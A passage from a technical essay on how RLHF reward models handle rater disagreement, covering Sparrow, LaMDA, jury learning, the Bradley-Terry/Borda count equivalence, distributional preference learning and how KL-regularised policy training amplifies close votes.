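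DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, is an even weaker case. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) sets out 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, then rated whether it had done so on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". For training, the researchers reduced the scale to "break" or "follow" and discarded "unsure". They also collected preferences between responses and turned each tie into an evenly split label, but this again recorded one person's indecision rather than disagreement between raters.

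Only a side study of 1,078 dialogues had two people independently rate each dialogue against each rule, and the researchers state that this was not their usual protocol. When they trained classifiers on part of this data, they counted a rule as broken if either rater thought so. A single rater's objection therefore counted for more than it did under LaMDA's majority rule, but the resulting label still does not show that the raters disagreed.

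The side study also suggests why DeepMind favoured detailed rules. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any of the specific harm rules, compared with 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Asking narrower questions therefore reduced how much disagreement entered the data. Sparrow's reward model distinguished between rules but not between raters.

Meta tested ways of using differences between people to decide whose feedback to ignore. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) presents a public chatbot that was meant to keep learning from its users, some of whom would be trolls. The researchers tested methods that gave each user a trust score based on behaviour across many examples, and planned to use such methods to filter future training data. In the accompanying study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) found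 that judging users worked better than judging each message separately. This approach is a sensible protection against sabotage, but it treats a consistent difference from other people as a warning sign.

The table applies the four senses of use to the projects that had several people judge the same item, even if only occasionally.

| Project | Raters per item | Recorded | Used to check raters | In the training target | Changed what the model was trained to do |
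|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (2018) | Up to 16 for scores, 14 for pairs | Yes | No, tested self-consistency instead | Yes for pairs; averaged for scores | No |
| LaMDA (2022) | Five for quality, three for safety | Collected | Not reported | No, majority vote | No |
| Sparrow (2022) | Usually one, two in a side study | In the side study | Not reported | No, either rater's objection counted | No |
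| Group statements (2022) | Four or five | Yes, with written opinions | No, tested self-consistency instead | Yes, separately for each person | Yes |

### Methods for telling raters apart

Robotics researchers also tried to learn several sets of preferences at once. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), Myers, Bıyık and colleagues asked people with different preferences to rank robot behaviours, then fitted a mixture of reward functions to the rankings. Kaufmann and colleagues place this approach midway between learning a single reward function and learning several.

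The choice of rankings was deliberate. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which covers the same line of research, cites a theoretical result implying that pairwise comparisons alone can't separate such a mixture. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first in the divided population. InstructGPT's raters also produced rankings, but OpenAI split them into pairs for training.

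A more direct solution is to record who gave each label, which researchers working on text classification were already doing by 2021. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model to detect hate speech in 27,665 social media posts, each labeled by at least three of 18 people. The model processed the text in shared layers and had a separate output for each person, trained only on that person's labels. A majority vote across the outputs could then produce a single label if one was needed.

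This predicted the majority's verdict slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 59.5 compared with 57.3. Training took 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5. The variation between the 18 predictions also matched people's actual disagreement more closely than the ordinary model's confidence did. Results were mixed on a second dataset about emotions, where 29 of the 82 raters had labeled fewer than 1,000 training examples and some outputs had too little training data.

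Anthropic's early preference data might have suited this method, because its 20 or so most active crowdworkers had each judged about 6,500 comparisons. But each worker had written their own conversations, so it would have been hard to tell differences in values from differences in subject matter.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Jury Learning* how to model individual raters who had each labeled very few comments. Their dataset had 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each, from 17,280 people, most of whom had rated about 20 comments. The model combined representations of the text, the individual rater, and the rater's groups, defined by traits such as age or political affiliation, so it could learn from similar people while still allowing for individual differences. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average,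 compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating of a comment for everyone.

The user then chose a jury, for instance six men and six women. The system repeatedly drew matching jurors from the dataset, predicted their ratings and reported the median jury's decision. When 18 online moderators chose juries, 14% of the classifications changed. Gordon and colleagues argued that a soft label is not enough for this purpose, because it shows how many people disagree but not who they are.

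These classifiers judged existing text and didn't train a chatbot, but the techniques needed only a rater's identity and enough labels. The main preference pipelines hadn't adopted them. In November 2022, the same month as the DeepMind study, Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote in *The Expertise Problem* that state-of-the-art RLHF algorithms assumed all evaluations came from the same distribution. They were mostly concerned with differences in expertise, but the same assumption also prevents a model from accounting for differences in values.

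### Whether research prototypes count

The two projects that kept the spread of raters' views could be dismissed as experiments. Kreutzer and colleagues had only 400 pairs of translations. Bakker and colleagues wrote that their system needed considerable further work before deployment. It also mediated between small groups instead of answering users' requests.

Some human-feedback training did use disagreement between raters before AI feedback arrived. The translation study used vote shares as training targets, and the DeepMind study went further by making disagreement the reason for its system. Even a prototype is enough to disprove the claim that nobody had ever used this signal, so that claim is not a valid defense of AI labelers.

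An exception is not enough to support the critics' claim that the switch to AI labelers discarded something. *Constitutional AI* replaced the harmlessness labels in Anthropic's pipeline, where one crowdworker had judged each comparison. It did not affect a DeepMind experiment on political consensus. The prototypes would count as a loss only if developers had been on the way to adopting their methods when AI labelers arrived.

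Sparrow and the consensus system built by Bakker and colleagues both came from DeepMind, within two months of each other. They used the same base model and shared five authors. DeepMind evidently knew how to keep people's preferences separate, but it still trained Sparrow, its general chatbot, on single judgments. Keeping preferences separate also didn't require a person to judge every statement. Once trained, Bakker and colleagues' reward model could estimate a new participant's preferences from a written opinion alone, so an automated judge could represent several views if developers gave it those views as input.

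## How a reward model averages raters it cannot tell apart

In the main pipelines, the reward model was trained on all the raters' labels pooled together, with nothing to show who gave which label. Disagreement could still affect its scores, because raters with different views pushed them in different directions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that under idealised conditions a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. If this holds for real pipelines, raters' disagreement did shape the scores, in a way determined by the loss function.

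### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the rater's identity. Hidden context can also be the date, a lapse of attention, or the question the rater was answering, as when a developer mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

Let z stand for the hidden context and u(a, z) for the value of response a in that context. If z is the rater's identity, each rater has their own value for each response. A rater who compares a with b picks the one with the higher value. The vote share p(a, b) is the probability that a wins for a randomly chosen z, counting a tie as half a win. The reward model is not given z, so it can learn only from these vote shares.

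For m responses, the Borda count of a is its average vote share against the others:

BC(a) = [ sum of p(a, c) over all other responses c ] / (m − 1)

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) use this version in *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead divide by m and count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, which changes the numbers but not the order.

### Why the scores follow the total number of wins

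Suppose every pair of responses appears equally often in the data. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the predicted vote share of a against b. If r(a) rises slightly, the cross-entropy loss on that pair, with the actual vote shares as the label, changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), the predicted vote share minus the actual one. A prediction that is too low therefore pushes the score up, and one that is too high pushes it down. At the minimum, the pushes from all the pairs that include a cancel out:

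sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all c = sum of p(a, c) over all c

Each response's predicted total of wins must equal its observed total. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, because an overestimate against one rival can offset an underestimate against another.

If r(a) is higher than r(b), the model predicts a larger vote share for a than for b against every third response, and more than half the vote for a against b. The predicted total for a is therefore higher. Since predicted totals equal observed ones, a must also have more observed wins. Dividing a response's wins by m − 1 gives its Borda count, so the model ranks responses by Borda count.

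As with a single hard label, the loss has no minimum if one response wins every vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty of (λ/2) · r(a)² for each response, where λ sets how strongly it pulls scores towards zero. The condition becomes

λ · r(a) + sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum of p(a, c)

The left side still rises with the score, so the order stays the same. But the totals no longer match exactly, and the model predicts fewer wins for any response with a positive score than that response actually got.

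Others had noticed the connection earlier. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, proved that a version of the Borda count and a Bradley-Terry fit both converge to an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition, even when the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They studied rankings in general and did not consider hidden context. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also credit the equivalence to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues.

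### Three responses and two groups of raters

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A 60% majority then prefers A to either rival, and everyone prefers B to C. But B has the highest average vote share across its two pairings, at 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

Fitting the reward model gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Its predictions differ from all three votes:

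| Pair | Actual vote share of the first | Predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The totals still match, with 1.2 wins for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C in both columns. These are also the points each would average in a Borda election, where voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second.

No set of scores can reproduce these votes. To predict 60% for both of A's contests, the model would have to score B and C equally, yet every rater prefers B to C. The best fit loses some accuracy on the two split votes to get closer to the unanimous one. It puts B ahead of A, but only by a small margin in total loss over the three pairs, with 1.68 against at least 1.69 for any scores that put A level with B or ahead of it.

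The minority influenced the result. If everyone had shared the majority's ranking, A would have come first. B came out above A because the 40% put A last, while the majority put B second. But the scores don't show that there were two groups, and they place B above A even though most people prefer A.

An even split between three groups can hide the disagreement completely. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each response averages half the vote across its two pairings, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, just as it would if every rater had chosen at random.

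### When the order matches average utility

One natural aim is to rank responses by average utility, the mean of u(a, z) over all raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches this ranking if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition that excludes odd distributions.

Mistakes from inattention might come close to meeting that requirement. Differences in values usually won't, because some responses divide people more than others, and a person who dislikes one response will tend to dislike similar ones. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about inattention than about differences in values, which critics of AI labelers care about more.

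A counterexample in the same paper is similar to the worked example. Response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, none of whom value A. C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. But B has the highest average vote share, 0.65 compared with 0.6 for A, so the reward model ranks it first.

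In their other main example, a hypothetical company trains an assistant to help high school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while some low-income students lose advice they needed on how to afford college.

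Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose one point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20%, students who need it, gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 points. But only 20% of customers prefer an answer that mentions it, so the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 points below leaving it out. If the students gained 200 points instead of 20, the labels and scores would be the same.

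Each label records only which response won, so the strength of a rater's preference is lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each rater's utilities with percentiles and averaging them. A response that someone values above 95% of the alternatives counts as 0.95 for that person, whether it is slightly better than the next one or far better. They point out that this also has an advantage, since letting a small group with extreme preferences determine the result could be dangerous.

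They also trained a reward model on simulated comparisons between options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Higher options were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count. By that count, an option with an average utility of 0.9 ranks level with one worth 0.4 to everyone, because the first option loses to almost everything half the time.

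Real choices may preserve some information about how strongly people feel, because people choose less consistently when they barely care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry formula, picking an option they strongly prefer nearly every time and one they weakly prefer only slightly more than half the time. They calculate that if utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose the best possible option over the worst 99.3% of the time, the Borda winner has at least 16% of the highest achievable average utility. With many options and one comparison per user, no voting rule can guarantee more than about 39%.

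Much of the possible loss thus comes from asking for comparisons at all, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons. Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites numerical experiments suggesting that the Borda count may be close to optimal when the result is a full ranking instead of a single winner. A full ranking is closer to what a reward model provides.

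### Why a rater might misreport

Under Borda count, voters can sometimes help their favourite by lying about its rivals. In the worked example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If a little over a third of them (about 20% of all raters) do so, B's average vote share falls below 0.6 and A comes first. They risk little by lying because C is too far behind to win.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learning systems that act as voting rules, treats this as a serious weakness and describes annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their labels. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the outcome is a scoring function. They also cite research on ordinary classifiers in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the result substantially.

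For the early datasets, Dai and Fleisig's view seems more accurate. A contractor saw a handful of responses at a time and had no obvious stake in which one won. At OpenAI, the lie in the example would also have been risky, because honest raters all agree that B is better than C, so comparing the liar's answer with a colleague's would have exposed it. Anthropic had no such check, and a small group of crowdworkers supplied so many of its labels that three of them could have accounted for the 10%. Users who give feedback on a public chatbot and want to change its politics would have a stronger incentive to lie.

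### How far the result applies to real datasets

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs, a score function that can take any shape, and one fixed set of responses. The early datasets did not fully meet any of these conditions, but some departures matter more than others.

Limited data does the least damage. The first-order condition applies to whatever votes the developer has collected, so the scores still follow the observed totals, but those totals may misrepresent the population. If ten randomly chosen raters judged each pair in the worked example, B would come first in about 66% of datasets and A in 24%, with a tie in the rest.

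Uneven sampling can reverse the order no matter how much data there is. In the worked example, A overtakes B if raters compare those two more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. With the three evenly split groups, A comes out on top if raters compare A with B more often than the other pairs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to argue that the scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. Developers rarely sampled uniformly. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, chose pairs on which their reward predictors disagreed.

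Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which one response appears in almost every comparison. The reward model fits the votes on that response well but ranks two rarer responses in the wrong order. This error does no harm when the common response is better than both and the policy can produce it. But a policy that has to stay close to its starting model may be unable to produce it, and training then favours the worse of the two rarer responses.

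Duplicates have a similar effect. If the worked example included three near-copies of A, each splitting the vote evenly with A and with one another, A's average would be 0.54 and B's 0.52, so A would rank first even though no rater's preferences had changed. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note that the Borda count has this weakness and that chatbot responses are often very similar. They propose reweighting the loss to correct for it.

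The proof also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Actual reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the Borda result depends on unrestricted reward functions. When the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank one response below another even though everyone prefers the first, which the Borda count never does.

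Their counterexample describes each response by two numbers, x and y. One rater wants x + y to be high, and the other wants x to be low. With a few widely spaced responses and suitable weights on the two raters, the best-fitting score rises with x and ignores y. If a near-copy of a response has slightly lower x and somewhat higher y, both raters prefer the copy, but it gets a lower score than the original.

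Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can fail in the same way. Their proofs construct bad cases by placing responses to cause trouble, so they don't show how often large reward models go wrong. For linear scores, the problem disappears in an idealised setting where the compared responses are always the same distance apart and the directions between them are evenly spread, so better-chosen data may help.

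The assumption of a fixed set of responses fits RLHF worst. Dai and Fleisig point out that an election has a short list of candidates and each voter can rank them all. In RLHF, the possible responses are endless, each rater sees only a few, and the reward model must score text that nobody has judged. They separate the problem of combining people's preferences from the problem of generalising to new text, and the Borda theorem covers only the first. An and Du make the same point and conclude that classical theorems about the flaws of voting rules are suggestive but not conclusive for RLHF.

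When each prompt has its own responses, the Borda count for a prompt may include very few votes. With two responses, it is a majority vote, or one person's choice if there is only one rater. InstructGPT's raters ranked every response to a prompt, so the pairs for each prompt were nearly uniform, as the theorem requires, but usually only one rater ranked them. The reward model could average several people's preferences only by generalizing from one prompt to another.

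For example, A, B and C could be blunt, tactful and evasive answers. Thousands of prompts each provide one pair and one person's label. If the reward model treats all blunt answers alike, the labels add up to the votes in the worked example, and tactful answers come first. If it learns that people want bluntness when they ask for comments on their code and tact when they ask about their poetry, it counts the labels for code and poetry separately. The features it uses to generalise therefore determine which labels it counts together.

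A reward model can also infer context it isn't given. Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to train one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels without revealing which standard applied. They found that the model could infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

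The combined model then scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness. Merging the two standards produced a compromise, as one would expect from the theorem. The need to relabel is also relevant to raters' identities, because Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, and a reward model might have picked up some of their individual tastes from the way they wrote.

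### An election nobody designed

Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's labels. In the worked example, that user would choose A over B 42% of the time, but no rater chooses A at that rate, and neither does the group as a whole. An and Du call the loss function a hidden ballot and write that alignment already implements a voting rule, "often unintentionally".

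Using the Bradley-Terry loss selects the Borda count by default, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the same pairwise vote shares are enough for Copeland's rule. That rule ranks each option by how many rivals it beats in a majority vote, and it would put A first. To use it, the developer would need to estimate the vote on each pair instead of giving each response one score. Neither rule is obviously better, since most raters rank A first but none ranks B last. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that important questions of principle might call for majority rule.

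Whose preferences counted most was just as accidental. The loss weights each label equally, however many come from the same rater, so Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers had most of the influence on its reward model. OpenAI, by contrast, had screened its raters.

Pooling raters' judgments put their disagreement into the training target, even in projects where only one person judged each comparison. Counting repeated judgments misses this disagreement because the raters judged different prompts, and their judgments were combined only in the reward model. The developers used their raters' differences as votes, though nobody had designed a voting system. There was no record of who had voted, and the loss function determined how the votes were counted.

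## What single labels still record, and what policy training does with a close vote

When only one rater judges each comparison, disagreement between raters shows up across comparisons. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, and a developer has 1,000 comparisons of this kind. If a randomly chosen person judges each one, about 700 labels will favour the detailed answer and about 300 the brief one.

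### One vote per comparison

If the reward model treats all 1,000 comparisons alike and gives the detailed answer the same margin m in each, the total loss is

loss = −700 · log σ(m) − 300 · log(1 − σ(m))

where σ is the logistic function. A larger m lowers the loss on the 700 labels and raises it on the 300. The two effects balance when σ(m) = 0.7, which gives a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, the same as with a soft label of 0.7. Liu and colleagues point out that mainstream reward models depend on this reasoning, often without their developers realising it.

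With 1,000 labels, the estimated margin would usually fall between 0.71 and 0.98. With ten labels, it could easily come out near zero or at twice the true value. The method therefore works only if the reward model can draw on many similar comparisons.

The reward model must also not memorise the labels. A large network that sees the same labels many times can learn the winner of each comparison. Its margins then grow towards certainty on all 1,000 comparisons, with 300 favouring the opposite side from the other 700, and the 70/30 split disappears. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with a single pass through their labels, which left little opportunity for memorisation.

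Finally, the developer has to assign raters to items at random. Anthropic's crowdworkers instead judged conversations they had started themselves. If the people who like detailed answers also ask most of the technical questions, the labels on technical questions reflect their taste rather than everyone's. Even with random assignment, the labels come only from the people the developer hired. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

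### What pooled labels cannot show

The 300 labels for the brief answer could come from a minority who always prefer brevity or from mistakes by people who prefer detail. An agreement rate is ambiguous in the same way. If the developer had recorded who gave each label, and each rater had judged enough comparisons, the two explanations would be easy to distinguish. Consistent preferences would make nearly all of each rater's choices go one way, while mistakes would leave every rater with mixed choices. Without names, the developer couldn't distinguish them however many labels it collected.

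Single labels may also fail to show whether a given comparison was contested. The same 700 and 300 would result if everyone preferred the detailed answer in 700 comparisons and the brief one in the other 300. Two raters judging the same comparison would then always agree, but if each comparison split 70/30, they would agree only 58% of the time. The reward model can distinguish these cases only if something in the text indicates which answer people will prefer.

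Other information would be missing no matter how many people judged each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider algorithms that receive unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, but not the hidden context, and always produce the same scores from the same data. They prove that every such algorithm has some population for which its scores rank responses in the wrong order of average utility.

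In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raised average utility when the students who needed it gained 20 points each. If they gained only two points each, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4. The algorithm would receive the same data in both cases and have to give the same ranking, which would be wrong in one of them.

Knowing the customers' names would not help here, because each customer also makes the same choice in both cases. Pairwise labels therefore did not record strength of feeling, so AI labelers did not remove it.

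### Predicting a range of scores

Single labels can nevertheless reveal that some responses divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning for this purpose. Their main version replaces the single score for a response with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve of how much different people, or people applying different criteria, might value it. The predicted chance that A beats B is

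P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible under this formula. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels, so it doesn't assume a bell curve.

The evidence that a response's score has a wide spread comes from its results against different rivals. Suppose a weak response has a mean score of −1 and a strong one a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A response with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation would beat the weak one 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation were 3, it would beat them 63% and 37% of the time. An ordinary reward model could fit those last two rates only by scoring the weak and strong responses close together, which would contradict the strong one's win rate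 of more than 99% against the weak one. A large spread for the middle response explains all three results, even if only one rater judged each comparison.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the total variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means. The remainder comes from the spread around each mean. They trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and both together:

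| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mixed two standards, but the hidden context in this test was the labeling objective, not the rater. One version's 0.89 leaves 11% of the variation in helpfulness unexplained and the other version leaves 37%, so neither figure reliably limits how much raters' differences could account for. Only the drop from the separate datasets to the combined one is consistent enough to rely on.

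A developer can use the spread by scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range, so that a response that is very bad by some standard no longer gets a high score. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, this reduced how often the fixed-level version scored a harmful response above a safe one from 32.1% to 13.4%, compared with 25% for the ordinary combined model. The fixed-level version still predicted helpfulness labels as well as before. The researchers tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

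The size of the predicted spread is harder to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A spread of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself. The r² figures are unaffected because they are ratios, so the multiplier cancels.

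Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels for each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response has an 80% chance of clearing the first and a 40% chance of clearing the second, its mean must be 0.77 and its standard deviation 0.91. A response with the same mean and a third of the standard deviation would clear the low bar about 99% of the time and the high bar about 22%. In their experiments, however, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the standard deviation is partly a machine's estimate.

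### Whether margins shrink where raters split

If the sampling argument is right, an ordinary reward model will give smaller margins between two responses when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and on HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five raters each. They counted a comparison as divided if raters chose opposite winners, unless every rater's preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

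They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on every individual label and examined 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that a reward model assigned to whichever response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference:

| Type of comparison | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the winner | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.58 | 0.63 |
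| Raters were divided | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Margins shrank when most raters saw little difference between the responses. When raters saw a difference but disagreed about which response was better, margins shrank slightly in HelpSteer2 and hardly at all in MultiPref. Given one strongly divided comparison and one other, choosing the one with the smaller margin would have identified the divided one 44% of the time in MultiPref and 49% in HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance.

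The dissenting labels made the reward model less confident even on comparisons without dissent. When Zhang and colleagues trained on majority votes in MultiPref, the model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 on comparisons where no rater opposed the winner. Training on every label lowered this to 0.67, even though the ideal prediction for those comparisons is close to 1. The model had apparently learned that people often disagree, but not which comparisons they disagree on. This would be expected if it could not recognise a divisive comparison from its text and so averaged it with uncontroversial ones. A larger model with more data might do better, since these had 8 billion parameters and only about 10,000 training comparisons.

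The original mean-and-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the divided comparison 55% of the time in MultiPref and 57% in HelpSteer2, and it was much worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which response raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues' version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly raters felt, raised those figures to 62% and 58%, which is still a weak signal.

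Later work also found that existing models do poorly on comparisons that divide people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how closely models' preference ratings tracked people's. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation fell from 0.25 on all 500 comparisons to 0.11 on the 65% with the most disagreement. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because when opinions cancel out, people's average ratings vary less between comparisons, which leaves less for any model to predict.

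Other researchers have changed the reward model instead. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight reward models on data with several raters per comparison and uses their combined votes to predict the human split. Training adds one model at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error. Together, the models matched the observed vote shares better than any single deterministic model could. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues draw many possible scores for each response, so the scores for a response that half the raters love and half hate can form two peaks instead of one broad curve. When they compared these scores with repeated human labels, the number of peaks tended to rise with disagreement. For ordinary policy training, though, they average the scores into a single number, which removes the peaks.

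### From a close vote to a lopsided policy

Policy training seeks the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, here called the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. This penalty was still the most common safeguard in 2026, according to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The best possible policy has a simple form:

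policy probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

The reference model's odds of response A over response B are therefore multiplied by exp(margin/β). If the reward model has learned a vote share of p for A, the margin is ln(p/(1−p)) and the multiplier is (p/(1−p))^(1/β).

Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 and trained their reward model to predict log odds, so the formula applies directly to their project. Dividing the log odds by 0.05 raises the odds to the power of 20. A 60/40 vote has odds of 1.5 to 1, and 1.5 to the power of 20 is about 3,300.

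| Vote | Reward margin | Multiplier at β = 0.05 | Share of A if the reference model splits evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 3,300 | 99.97% |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 23 million | over 99.9999% |

The result is so lopsided because the penalty is small. With a 60/40 vote, moving from an even mixture to A every time raises the average reward by 0.20 and adds only 0.035 in penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, where the penalty is strongest, training turns an 80/20 vote into a preference of about a million to one.

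The reference model can strengthen or weaken this effect, because the multiplier applies to the reference model's odds. If it writes a brief answer nine times out of ten and 60% of raters prefer detail, the best policy still writes a detailed answer 99.7% of the time. The starting odds between two specific texts can be far more extreme. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference model usually assigned one of them an overwhelmingly higher probability. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because every extra word makes a text less probable.

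The KL penalty only partly explains the loss of minority views, though both groups blame it. Xiao and colleagues themselves show that a policy trained without the penalty would always give the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. The penalty keeps the policy from that extreme, but its usual weight is too small to preserve anything close to the original vote.

The same arithmetic magnifies errors in the reward model. Suppose people are evenly split and the reward model learns from 100 single labels. A typical chance error in the margin is 0.2, which the policy formula turns into odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of one answer. With 1,000 labels, the typical error still produces odds of about 3.5 to 1. So when a vote is close, the answer the trained model consistently gives can depend on which raters happened to judge which comparisons.

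### Why real training stops short

The formula describes the best policy that unlimited training could find, but actual training is limited. Stiennon and colleagues generated about a million summaries while training their policy on roughly 270,000 Reddit posts, or fewer than four per post. The policy could not learn the winning answer for each post separately and had to learn general habits that raised the score across many posts. Training also slows as it succeeds, because the policy learns from its own samples. Once it rarely writes brief answers, few samples remain to push it further from them.

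Developers also have good reason to stop training early. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. Raters liked the summaries more at first. With further optimisation the summaries got worse, though their predicted quality stayed high, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores. Xiao and colleagues believe, from public information, that OpenAI used early stopping to counter this kind of problem. They argue that it can reduce the bias against minority views but not remove it, because training still has the same lopsided target.

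*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of the training objective on a policy's concentration from the effect of incomplete training. It measures concentration as the probability that two samples from a policy are identical, which for two options is the same formula as inter-rater agreement. With a 60/40 vote, a policy that matched the vote would score 0.52, and the best policy at a β of 0.05 would score 0.999. If the actual policy gave the majority answer 80% of the time, it would score 0.68. That is 0.16 higher than the vote, because the objective adds 0.48 and incomplete training takes away 0.32. The paper presents this as a way to account for the difference and does not measure the two parts in a real model.

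Users may not see the variety that survives training. Stiennon and colleagues generated the summaries for their final human evaluations at temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely next piece of text at every step. At that setting, a policy that only slightly favours one kind of answer can give it nearly every time.

### Matching the vote instead

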